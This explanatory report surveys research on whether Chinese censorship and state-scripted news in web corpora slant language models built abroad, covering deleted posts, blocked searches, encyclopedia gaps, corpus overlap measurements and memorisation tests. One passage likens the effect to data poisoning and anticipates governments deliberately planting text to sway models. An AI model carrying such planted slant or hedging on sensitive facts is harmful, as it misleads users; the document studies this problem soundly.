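# Can censored web corpora pass state information controls into models trained elsewhere?

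## How a censored web could affect a model built abroad

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it copied from the public internet. Some of that text is in Chinese, and most people who write in Chinese live under a government that deletes criticism, punishes some authors and supplies newspapers with articles to print. American and European companies that do not offer their chatbots in China do not have to satisfy its censors, but researchers have begun to ask whether Chinese controls affect these companies' models through the text they learn from.

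*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reproduces two ChatGPT answers that show what such an effect might look like. Both answer a request in Chinese to talk about the Uyghur people, with the same wording and grammar, written once in Simplified characters (the main script of mainland China) and once in Traditional characters (the main script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). The answer to the Simplified request read like an encyclopedia entry. It described a minority in the northwest with a Turkic language, Muslim beliefs, farming and herding, music, dance and festivals, and ended by mentioning some recent tension with the Han, China's majority, owing to social, religious and political factors. The answer to the Traditional request briefly mentioned language and religion, then described surveillance, large-scale camps, forced abandonment of faith and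 culture, genocide, and international demands that Beijing stop.

Ahmed and Knockel, the first two authors, had published the same two answers a year earlier in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024). That article identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and attributes the English versions to Google Translate. One pair of answers proves little, because chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next. The contrast also does not show which answer the training text skewed, since much Traditional Chinese writing comes from places that have their own disputes with Beijing. Still, the pair shows why Ahmed and Knockel worry that Chinese speakers abroad could encounter, in an American chatbot, the controls that Beijing designed for people in China.

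The idea predates ChatGPT. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) worked with word embeddings, an earlier technique that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. They pointed out that researchers studying biased training data had dealt mainly with prejudice and discrimination, and had hardly examined governments that actively shape the data. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) extended the argument to AI built in democracies. They added that text from free countries is also useful to governments that build AI for repression.

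### From the web page to the answer

A deletion in Beijing can change a model's answer in Toronto only if several things happen in sequence, and the effect could weaken or disappear at any step.

The effect on a model starts with what people can publish. Yang and Roberts describe how governments block websites, delete messages, add propaganda and frighten people into censoring themselves. How much this matters for a language depends on where its speakers live. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers are in mainland China, so anyone gathering Chinese text draws largely on an internet that one government manages. Writers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora could in principle supply what is missing, but they are comparatively few.

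Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically and save copies. A web corpus is a collection of text gathered this way and used for training. The best-known source is Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The big companies disclose much less about later commercial models. A crawler can copy only what is open to it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets often put no paywall around their articles, while some independent newspapers are suing to stop AI companies from using theirs without payment. State writing may therefore take up a larger share of a crawl than of what people read. However, a page that a crawler saved before a censor found it stays in the archive.

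Raw crawls contain a lot of junk text, so developers filter them. In *FineWeb2*, for example, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracted the text from the page code and used a classifier to identify its language. They then grouped near-identical documents and kept one from each group. Finally, they filtered the documents using rules of thumb about form, such as how often words repeat or how many lines end in punctuation. This left five billion documents in over a thousand languages.

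None of these tests checks who wrote a page or on whose orders, so a tidy article from a state news agency should pass them. Removing duplicates does limit repeated official text, though probably by accident. If a hundred newspapers print the same official text, perhaps one copy survives. But copies that differ enough survive separately, and Penedo and colleagues then repeat some documents in the training set more than others, partly according to how many duplicates each had. This can restore some of the weight of widely copied text.

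*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a plain-language account by Waight's team in Good Authority, notes that developers could block this influence at this stage by excluding state sources. Filtering out a list of official websites would remove only some of the material, because official phrasing spreads to other sites and into ordinary users' writing. Filtering also cannot restore pages that censors have removed.

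The developer then pretrains the model on the corpus. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text, which it handles as numbered tokens that may each be a word, part of a word or a single character. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the developer adjusts its parameters (the many internal numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining favours true statements only indirectly, to the extent that they are common in the corpus.

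Tokens also explain how two scripts for one language can lead to two answers. Characters that differ between Simplified and Traditional Chinese have different computer codes, so a model receives them as different input. In the request about the Uyghurs, four of the seven characters differ. To the model, the Simplified version resembles text written mostly on the mainland, and the Traditional version resembles text written mostly elsewhere. The other three characters and the grammar are identical, so a lot of what the model learned in one script could still carry over to the other.

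A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a given style. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from larger models and more pretraining data. The more developers do after pretraining, the more chances they have to overwrite a slant that came from the web, even unintentionally. But the slant may also survive, since thousands of example answers in English about cooking and software need not change how the model answers questions about Xinjiang in Chinese. Post-training could even make the problem worse if it teaches the model to be cautious about politics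 in general, and the model then answers vaguely where it would otherwise have stated a thinly documented fact.

Any influence that remains may affect answers differently depending on the user's language, because a model tends to draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question. Cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of something a model learned from text in another, can reduce this difference. For example, English reports about the camps may supply what Chinese pages lack. Waight and colleagues note that companies could also eliminate the difference by translating questions behind the scenes or by extensive further training. In their view, that would remove a visible symptom of the influence without removing the influence itself. This matters because much of the research compares languages, and identical answers in Chinese and English could mean either that there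 is no slant or that the slant has spread evenly to both.

### Text removed and text added

Censorship, which removes text, and propaganda, which adds it, can have the same effect on a model that learns only the proportions of views in its training data. Suppose a hundred passages about a policy are in circulation, fifty critical and fifty favourable. If censors delete forty of the critical passages, ten of the remaining sixty are critical, or one in six. If the censors delete nothing and the state publishes two hundred more favourable passages, fifty of the three hundred are critical, which is also one in six.

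Real models learn specific facts as well as proportions, so adding favourable text and deleting criticism should affect them differently. The added text leaves all fifty critical passages in the corpus, with their names, dates and places. The deletions leave only ten, and any fact that appeared only in the other forty is gone from the corpus in that language. Deletion should therefore show up more in missing facts, and addition more in tone. The effects overlap, however, because deleting criticism also makes the average tone more favourable, and enough added text can obscure a fact without deleting it.

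Researchers with a collection of state-written articles can detect added text by searching a corpus for the same phrasing, or by training a model on the articles and observing what changes. Detecting removed text requires something outside the censored corpus, such as an uncensored work on the same subjects or a record of what the censors deleted. Even then, a gap may only mean that nobody wrote the page. Yang and Roberts faced this problem with Baidu Baike, a mainland Chinese online encyclopedia. They concede that without the company's internal lists, it is impossible to know how many of its missing entries are the direct result of censorship.

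Much text fits both categories. For example, an article in a party newspaper adds material to the web, but its author has also left things out.

### Missing facts, favourable tone and hedging

Favorable tone and omission are also separate effects on a model's answers. An answer may give every relevant fact and still flatter the government, or it may leave out the most important fact while keeping a neutral tone.

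A tester can check for a missing fact by asking for it directly and marking the reply right or wrong, but a wrong reply is harder to interpret. When a model does not give a fact in one language (a knowledge gap), it may never have learned the fact, or it may be unable to retrieve it in that language. Only asking the same question in other languages helps to tell these apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the camps in its reply to the request in Traditional characters, so its training had included them, and their absence from the Simplified answer cannot be plain ignorance. However, neither request asked about camps, and a direct question in Simplified characters might have brought them up.

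There is no correct tone to check an answer against. Researchers usually measure favourability, which is how positively an answer portrays a government, leader or institution, by having a judge choose the more favourable of two answers. The judge may be a person or another language model, and either can be biased. The result is also relative. If an answer in Chinese is more favourable to the Chinese government than the same model's answer in English, attributing the difference to the Chinese state takes further evidence, because English-language writing about China has its own slant.

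Refusals, where the model declines to answer, are easy to count, but they don't show whether the model could have supplied the fact. Hedging is harder to count because it consists of neutral, vague or qualified wording where a fact or a judgement would have been possible, and because a hedge is sometimes the honest answer. The main difficulty with both is identifying the cause. During post-training, developers teach models to be careful with politics, sex and violence, and a model may be more careful in one script than in another for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship. A fair test therefore has to include harmless subjects, and preferably other governments too.

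The Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs would score differently on each of these measures. A check for facts would show that it omits the camps. A judge comparing the two answers would surely find it more favourable to Beijing, although it does not praise the government. A count of refusals would not include it, though it hedges heavily by attributing tension to "some social, religious and political factors".

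### Bias that no developer built in

Ahmed and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for a tendency in a model's answers that comes from training on censored text, meaning what remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship under state rules. A model with this bias would be less likely to reflect views that censors routinely prohibit and more likely to reflect those they allow, even if nobody at the company that built it intended or noticed this.

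Developers can also build censorship into a model themselves. A chatbot must pass official tests of its political content before it can be legally offered in mainland China, and several Chinese models refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Western companies sometimes intervene in their products' politics too. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission that a change to its software had steered the Grok chatbot towards a particular political topic. Where a developer has reason to suppress an answer, a model's silence about Tiananmen could come from the training text, later tuning or both. Models built outside China are therefore a better test of the training text's influence, though an imperfect one, because outsiders rarely know what the companies did in post-training.

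Beijing certainly means to influence what its citizens read, but Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on foreign models has so far been a by-product of that effort. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to change how a model behaves, except that here nobody needs to have had the model in mind. Writing in Good Authority, the same team report no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try in future, if some have not already begun. Such an effort would need to conceal its source, which chatbots already do when they repeat a party newspaper's phrasing without the masthead that shows who published it.

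## What the state removes from and adds to the Chinese-language web

*Missing Links* (2023), a study of search censorship by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes how the Chinese government leaves most daily censorship to private companies. Websites are responsible for what their users post, and the authorities can fine a company that controls it badly or revoke its licence. The rules are broad. For example, 2019 standards for short videos forbid harming the image of revolutionary heroes and promoting a decadent outlook on life, and 2020 provisions require producers to prevent improper comments on natural disasters. Each company generally has to write its own list of forbidden words, and any two companies' lists overlap little on average. Researchers therefore cannot look up what is missing from the Chinese web and have to infer it from what disappears or fails to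 turn up.

### Deleted posts

In 2013, King, Pan and Roberts argued that China's censors aim mainly to prevent collective action, such as protests, challenging the view that they delete criticism of the government (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019, *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*). The three political scientists had collected nearly 3.7 million social media posts from the first half of 2011, on 85 topics that ranged from dissidents to a video game. They drew a random sample of about 127,000 and repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. About 13% of posts disappeared, the great majority within a day of being posted.

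Whether censors deleted a post depended mostly on the event it discussed, and hardly at all on whether it attacked or defended the government. They deleted about 80% of posts on the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, but only about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. They also targeted a rumour that salt protects against radiation, which had set off panic buying after the Fukushima accident but had nothing to do with the state. A post that accused the party of breaking its promise of constitutional government, and referred to Tiananmen, stayed up. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted at a high rate all the time. In a follow-up, the team opened its own social media site in China, using the same software as existing sites, and again found that criticism of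 leaders and policies routinely appeared.

If this is right, deleting posts should deprive a model of facts but have little effect on its tone. When censors remove four in five posts about a local protest, both for and against, the balance of opinion in the remaining posts stays the same, but a small protest may be left with no description. Crawlers will seldom save these posts before they are deleted, since a crawler that visits a site every few weeks is unlikely to catch a post that lasts less than a day.

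Gueorguiev and Malesky are among those who contest the finding. *Dilemma of Criticism*, another study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts it with work arguing that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Part of the disagreement may arise because orders to newspapers concern news, whereas King, Pan and Roberts counted posts by ordinary people. Those posts also date from the year before Xi Jinping became party leader, and the official list of prohibited content has grown since.

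The method also misses posts that a website's filters blocked before publication and posts that people decided not to write. King, Pan and Roberts suspected that threats, violence and the resulting self-censorship were the most important things they could not observe. Nobody can count unwritten posts, so researchers can at best compare what people write under different rules.

### Blocked searches

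A 2023 Citizen Lab study covered eight search services available in China, including the search engines Baidu and Sogou, the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing, and the microblogging site Weibo. The researchers searched for the names of 18,863 notable people, taken from Wikipedia without regard to politics. At least one service censored the results for 1,054 of them (5.6%). The researchers shortened each blocked query until only the characters that triggered the censorship remained. They then tested about half a million words from blocklists previously discovered in other Chinese products the same way, and ended up with 60,774 distinct rules. Many concerned pornography, drugs, weapons, gambling or fraud. The political and religious rules covered Xi Jinping and his family, other leaders, dissidents, the 1989 protests, slogans against the party, Falun Gong and other banned spiritual groups.

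The rules also cover ways people try to evade them, such as lookalike characters for Xi's name or the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name written backwards. Some of the criticism that survives presumably uses newer coded language, and a model may not connect a pun with the person it stands for. Crude rules also restrict unrelated content. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for Winnie the Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi. Bing restricted every query that contained the character "Xi", including queries naming at least one actress.

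Often the user still gets results, but only from approved sites. For 83 sensitive names that all three web search engines restricted, the researchers found results from 326 domains. Of these, 241 belonged to state-approved news outlets, 77 to party or government bodies, and eight to others. Services also add rules in response to the news. In three months of testing with current articles, the researchers found between 155 and 4,438 further rules per service, including one on Weibo for "Chinese spy balloon".

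Blocking a search does not delete pages, so these figures do not measure missing text. Blocking affects a web corpus indirectly, because someone in China who looks up a sensitive name and then writes about it will mostly have official sources to work from. Pages that the search engine hides also lose readers, and their authors may stop writing as a result.

### Two encyclopedias

Blocking Chinese Wikipedia in China also reduced what people outside China wrote there, although Chinese censors did not edit the site. The Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, blocked the site intermittently from its early years and has blocked the entire Chinese-language edition since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite two studies of the effects. Zhang and Zhu found that after a 2005 block cut the site's readership, contributions fell even among users whom the block did not affect, because they had less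 incentive to write. Pan and Roberts estimated that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by around three million page views a day. Mainland readers can still reach it with a virtual private network, software that routes traffic through another country, but very few seem to do so.

Mainland readers turned to Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by the search company Baidu. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, about sixteen times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its size has made it attractive as training text, even though word embeddings trained on it represent political concepts such as democracy quite differently from those trained on Chinese Wikipedia.

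Chinese Wikipedia lets editors stay anonymous and publishes their changes at once, while Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and reviews every change before publication. On pages about national leaders, politics or the military, Baidu Baike's rules accept only government outlets as sources, such as the news agency *Xinhua* and the party newspaper *People's Daily*. *How do Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia filter contribution* (2013) describes gatekeeping on both sites. Wikipedia's focused more on text of doubtful copyright and on accommodating regional varieties of Chinese, and Baidu Baike's more on politically sensitive content.

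A contributor to ChinaFile's *Can China's Approach to Internet Control Spread around the World?* noted that Baidu Baike closes some entries to ordinary editors, including those on Xi Jinping and the Dalai Lama. But according to the same contributor, Baidu Baike's entry about Wikipedia mentioned the 2015 block on the site and explained how to get around it.

Yang and Roberts list subjects that had a page on Chinese Wikipedia but none on Baidu Baike, including the "June 4th Incident" (the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989), the Democracy Wall (where people in Beijing put up political posters in the late 1970s), the legal activist Chen Guangcheng and the 1989 student leader Wu'erkaixi. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries on the June Fourth movement and on Wu'erkaixi, the site automatically returned an error. These errors are much better evidence of censorship than missing pages alone, because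 they show that the site would have rejected entries on those two subjects even if volunteers had written them.

Missing articles can be misleading evidence of censorship. In Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013), Jason Q. Ng looked up 5,143 terms, a mix of sensitive and popular ones, on Chinese Wikipedia and two mainland encyclopedias, Baidu Baike and Hudong. His program found a suitable article for 3,600 of them on Baidu Baike and 3,539 on Hudong. Terms with no match on either mainland site included Charter 08 (a manifesto for democratic reform), the Goddess of Democracy (a statue that students put up in Tiananmen Square) and the Great Firewall, but also gas giant planets, *Iron Man 3* and *500 Days of Summer*. Both sites did have an article on *500 Days of Summer* under a different Chinese title, so a researcher who counted every missing title as censorship would have wrongly included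 it.

Even when an article exists, its length can suggest that material is missing. The article on Ai Weiwei had over 20,000 characters on Wikipedia, 3,500 on Hudong and 2,000 on Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike's articles in the sample were on average about 50% longer than Wikipedia's. Ng conceded that people outside the mainland may just be more interested in Ai. If an omission was deliberate, an official, the company or a cautious volunteer could have made the decision. Hudong was open about some of its restrictions, and people who tried to edit certain locked pages saw a message that they were not allowed to edit "sensitive entries".

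### News written by the government

Added text is easier to trace, because the government has to tell newspapers what to print and its instructions sometimes leak. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) linked leaked propaganda directives to millions of newspaper articles from the previous decade. They used these links to study what they call scripted propaganda, articles that the government writes and that newspapers must reprint with light changes. Scripted articles were common, and they appeared in commercial newspapers as well as party ones. Readers of commercial newspapers would have no particular reason to think that the government had written them.

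SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, reports that the scripted share of front-page articles rose from 7% in 2012 to 20% in 2021. Four-fifths of party newspapers carried scripts almost daily, and during sensitive political events scripts made up more than half of all articles. Scripts also appeared online, where they accounted for about one in ten articles on the homepage of Sina, a popular news portal, between 2012 and 2019. Newspapers increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word, so removing duplicates from a training corpus could partly offset the growth.

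More than 60% of scripted articles dealt with nationalism and politics, another 20% with crime and crises, and 4% with seemingly neutral matters of daily life. In a case study of Chinese reporting on COVID-19, Waight and colleagues found that the government used scripts to limit and delay information about the outbreak, including before the Wuhan lockdown. A corpus from those weeks would include many articles about the virus but omit some of what reporters knew.

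According to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, the country's internet regulator forbids digital platforms to republish news from any source outside an official list. The list had 1,358 sources in 2021 and 1,456 in 2025. The ban covers news from international media and from accounts that individuals and organisations run on WeChat and Weibo. An article from an approved source can therefore spread to many portals, which cannot legally republish independent reports.

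Some state text comes from openly official sources. Xuexi Qiangguo is an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought, the party leader's official doctrine, and for reading approved news. The technology company Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the party's Publicity Department. In their later work on language models, Waight and colleagues combined 198,872 articles from the app with 530,694 scripted newspaper articles. They call this collection "state-coordinated media", though it covers only two of the many ways the state intervenes in the media.

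Counts based on the two collections will understate how much the state has added. They leave out, for example, comments posted for the government by people posing as ordinary users. Chinese internet users call these people the Fifty Cent Party, and Ng found no article on the term in either mainland encyclopedia. Thousands of short comments in different words are much harder to match to a source than a reprinted article.

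### What a foreign crawler can reach

A developer in California trains on the part of China's web that a crawler can open from abroad, and that part is shrinking. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025 from fourteen locations, including Shanghai. Each site got three attempts of up to fifteen seconds. From Shanghai, 91% of the sites opened normally. About two-thirds did from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half did from everywhere else. The lowest share was 47%, from the Netherlands.

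Deliberate blocking explains only a minor part of this. Up to 10% of the sites explicitly shut out foreign visitors, either by refusing the request or by hiding the site's address from foreign directory servers. The government of Anhui, a province of more than 60 million people, has done so consistently since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court since September 2023. Another 38 to 40% of requests timed out, which Brussee attributes mostly to network bottlenecks. A crawler would also miss pages that time out, but it can keep retrying for years, longer than Brussee did, and needs to succeed only once. Each attempt may be less likely to succeed than Brussee's, however, because websites tend to treat traffic from large data centres as spam, a problem Brussee avoided by sending requests through home internet connections.

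Brussee found no central plan behind the explicit blocks. Superiors grade local officials on their websites and fail them automatically for a leak of state secrets or a burst of bad publicity, but nobody checks whether the sites load abroad, so blocking foreign visitors is the safe choice. Officials also have some reason to worry about foreign readers. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office drew heavily on Chinese government websites for a report that warned of possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. The authorities later took down several of the source documents and reposted them without the sensitive passages.

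This complicates the idea that state text easily reaches foreign models. Articles meant to persuade are generally free to read, while the budgets, notices and court records that outsiders use to check them are becoming harder to obtain. Older material remains available in archives. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from all but one.

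Other restrictions affect text that the state did not write. In 2022 and 2023, foreign users lost access to several commercial databases, including Qichacha, which holds company records, and CNKI, a major collection of academic papers. MERICS, a think tank in Berlin, reports that the government is also publishing less, especially on subjects of international rivalry such as technology policy. Social media is even harder to reach. ChinaFile's *The Locknet Leaks Out* describes apps that require a Chinese phone number, an identity document or a face scan to register, and some that foreigners cannot even download. In 2011, by contrast, King, Pan and Roberts could gather posts for their study from open blogs and forums. A crawler that cannot log in will collect little of what people write inside such apps, whether or not censors have removed any of it.

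### Which subjects should be thin

These studies support some predictions that anyone with a large Chinese corpus could check. Accounts of particular protests, strikes and local scandals should be the scarcest, because censors remove them quickly whatever their slant and few people elsewhere write about them in any language. Material about dissidents, banned religions, leaders' families and censorship itself should be scarce on mainland sites but not in Chinese as a whole, because writers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora cover these subjects. The shortage should therefore be worse in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, though not total, because some overseas news sites also publish in Simplified.

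The same corpus should contain a great deal about leaders, party meetings and national achievements. Waight and colleagues place political meetings and leaders among the most heavily controlled subjects in Chinese media, and use soccer and the weather as a baseline because the state largely leaves them alone. But a corpus might contain thousands of reports of Xi Jinping's speeches and next to nothing about his divorce, so counting how often it mentions him would not reveal the gap. A normally harmless subject can also become sensitive. Weather reports should be much the same as anywhere else, but when a flood kills people, the rules on disaster comments apply and the government may send out a script.

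Ordinary complaints about policy are the hardest case to predict. If King, Pan and Roberts are right, criticism of food prices or schools should be common in text from the open blogs and forums of their time. It should be scarce there if censors target criticism as such. A shortage in later text would be hard to interpret, because many of the complaints may have moved to apps that foreign crawlers can't access.

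## How much state-written text is in training data

Chinese newspapers and websites publish so much official writing about leaders and party meetings that a crawler should have collected plenty of it. Waight and colleagues checked this in CulturaX, a free multilingual training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, made by combining and deduplicating several cleaned versions of Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with their own deduplicated collection of about 622,000 state-coordinated media articles, which came from scripted newspaper coverage and the Xuexi Qiangguo app.

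### Measuring copied text

To find copies, the researchers split each document into all its overlapping five-word sequences and computed the cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap, for pairs of documents. A search for identical articles would have missed most copies, because a crawled page also contains menus, advertisements and often several other articles. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the cosine similarity is the number of sequences the two documents share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. It ranges from 0, when they share none, to 1, when they share all of them.

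Waight and colleagues counted a news item and a web page as a match if their similarity, based on shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2. A 14-word item has 10 such sequences, because one starts at every word except the last four, and a 44-word page has 40. If the page copies eight consecutive words from the item, the two share four sequences, and their similarity is 4 / √(10 × 40) = 0.2. If the same eight words were scattered around the page, the two would share no five-word sequence and their similarity would be zero.

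Real documents are longer and need longer overlaps. An article of 504 words and a page of 2,004 words must share at least 200 sequences to reach 0.2, which could be one unbroken passage of 204 words. A short quotation is therefore not enough to reach 0.2. Even a page that reproduces a whole article falls below 0.2 if it has more than 25 times as many sequences as the article.

The researchers chose 0.2 as the cutoff after two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether each pair overlapped too much to have been written independently. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged 85.6% to be copied and the other 94.8%, so up to one in seven of the weakest matches may be accidental. "Copying" included cases where both documents took the words from a third. The assistants also recorded whether the two documents had the same main subject. At every level of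 similarity, their most common answer was that at least one document had no main subject, usually because the web page combined unrelated material.

### One Chinese document in sixty

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The rate was about the same among documents that mentioned soccer or the weather. Among documents that named leaders or political institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The keywords included Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the National People's Congress (China's legislature) and party congresses.

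Most of the matched pages overlap with a state article only in part, so the 1.64% figure does not mean that the state wrote that share of the documents. Waight and colleagues think the main cause of the overlap is the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet, whether or not anyone was ordered to print it. The page addresses support this, since only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers' list of 3,383 mainland news websites is unlikely to be complete.

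The ten domains with the most matches included sites run by the Beijing party committee, Xinhua and the central government, but also a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and one for reading fiction. Together, these ten contributed about 21,000 matches, less than 1% of the total. Common Crawl says it tries hard not to overload web servers, so prominent domains tend to be underrepresented, which may explain some of the spread across domains. Blocking every government and news site that the researchers could identify would still have left nearly nine-tenths of the matching text.

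Waight and colleagues also compared a 5% sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of state television's evening news, because their collection leaves out most of what the state publishes. The match rates rose for every keyword, including soccer and the weather. The increase for those two is little evidence of political control, because Xinhua also covers routine sports and weather.

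Deleting other pages can also raise the share of state-written text, even if the state publishes nothing new. A search like this one cannot detect pages that a censor removed or that people were afraid to write. The high rates for leaders and institutions could therefore come from an abundance of official text, a shortage of other text, or, most likely, both.

### Comparing the figures with Wikipedia

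Waight and colleagues write that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. Matched documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and documents with a Wikipedia address made up 0.0402%. This comparison is easy to misread because the first share covers pages anywhere on the web that contain official phrasing, while the second covers only pages on Wikipedia's own site. The second share therefore excludes articles that other sites copied from Wikipedia. If CulturaX's makers kept such a copy and discarded the original as a duplicate, that also lowered Wikipedia's share.

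The researchers made two fairer comparisons. One identified both state documents and Wikipedia pages by web address. Documents from gov.cn, the Chinese government's domain, or chinacourt.org, a court website, made up 1.65% of the total, again about 41 times Wikipedia's share. This comparison covers official websites, not scripted news.

The other comparison used text on both sides. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for overlaps with 745,640 Simplified Chinese Wikipedia articles, using the same 0.2 cut-off. These articles matched 0.13% of the documents. The state-coordinated collection contained fewer articles but matched about 12 times as many documents. On their project website, the researchers describe the 41-fold figure as a ratio of matching rates, but that ratio is about 12.

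Twelve to one is still a large imbalance between scripted or curated news and the largest uncensored encyclopedia in the language. The imbalance may be smaller in a finished model's training data, because developers often add Wikipedia separately rather than relying on a crawl to pick it up. The Pile, a widely used corpus, includes Wikipedia this way.

### Other corpora and other languages

CulturaX is one corpus, and developers differ in which languages and sites they include. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl and found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains, so official sites are available to anyone who starts from that archive. A single page was enough for a domain to count, so the search does not show how much text these sites contribute. Ahmed and colleagues add that Google already crawls the web for its search engine, and that if it trains Gemini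 on the same pages, the training data will include censored Chinese text.

It is hard to judge from web addresses how much of Common Crawl is Chinese, because many Chinese sites use .com or .net. Of the ten sites with the most documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, only one, Sina's financial news site, has an address ending in .cn. Common Crawl's statistics, which run to early 2026, do not list .cn among the 16 most common domain endings. The last of those, Spain's .es, accounts for 0.75% of pages over the archive's history. Asian domains as a whole grew from 6.62% of pages in 2019 to 8.89% in 2026.

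If one in twenty documents in a multilingual corpus were Chinese, a generous estimate, and 1.64% of those matched state-coordinated text, only about eight in every ten thousand documents would match. These matches would matter mainly when a user asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, because the model would then draw on a much smaller body of text in which official phrasing is common.

Some developers avoid the issue by excluding Chinese text. In *about language distribution*, the developers of the open corpus TxT360 told a user, Leon-Leee, that they had kept only English documents from Common Crawl and discarded the rest unprocessed. This removes Chinese-language state media along with everything else in Chinese, including Taiwanese newspapers and the writing of exiled dissidents. FineWeb2 keeps Chinese text, including official text.

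An English-only corpus can still contain state media, because governments also publish in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, also counts state media pages in FineWeb, the English-language counterpart of FineWeb2. State outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the pages in crawls from 2013 to 2020. The researchers class some of these outlets as independent and others as controlled. Controlled outlets made up 27 to 45% of the state media pages in the 2013 to 2015 crawls, and 58 to 69% in the 2019 and 2020 crawls. They therefore supplied one or two of every thousand pages in the corpus, and only some of those pages came from China.

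A count by outlet misses state text that other newspapers repeat. Waight and colleagues suggest that some scripted Chinese articles spread when news outlets abroad quote them, but the evidence they cite concerns Russia. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues, 2025) examined quotations in more than 100,000 articles that European media published between May 2018 and October 2019. It identified quotations that one outlet used after another had printed them, and used causal inference to estimate who had influenced whom. It found that Russian state-affiliated media influenced other outlets in ways that readers could not easily see. Chinese state media may have a similar influence, particularly on Chinese-language newspapers overseas, but the study did not measure it.

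A quotation may also promote the state's position less than a reprint does. A foreign newspaper that quotes Xinhua often names the agency or adds a critic's reply, and a model trained on the article learns from that context too.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search those companies' training data. But models sometimes memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a researcher can give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it produces the rest. This works only occasionally. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could reproduce about 1% of its training data.

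They therefore chose phrases that a model was especially likely to have memorised. They used a statistical procedure to select the 1,000 sequences of 20 words most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and the 1,000 most characteristic of other Chinese documents in CulturaX. The researchers then gave the first ten words of each sequence to five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet), which were set to always choose the most probable continuation, and compared the result with the real ending.

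The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other. The researchers divided this by the length of the longer text to get a score between 0 (identical) and 1, and counted a phrase as memorised if its score was below 0.4. Two endings of 20 characters each could therefore differ by at most seven changes. In a sample of 110 completions, research assistants recognised far fewer as reproductions above this threshold than below it.

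The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as the rates for the general web phrases. However, the threshold of 0.4 is fairly lenient. One completion passed at 0.37 even though its meaning differed from the original. The original phrase referred to countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, and the model wrote that they want to develop while keeping their own unique culture. That looks like a reasonable guess based on familiarity with the style. About half of the state completions also passed a stricter threshold of 0.2.

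Official Chinese is full of fixed formulas, so a model might guess the second half of a slogan without having memorised it. To test this, the researchers measured how predictable the endings were. They took a random 5% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 9.5 million, and recorded every ending that followed each ten-word beginning. They then calculated the entropy of each beginning, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the proportion of cases with a particular ending. Entropy is zero if a beginning always has the same ending and log 2 if it has two equally common endings. It increases as endings become more numerous and more evenly spread.

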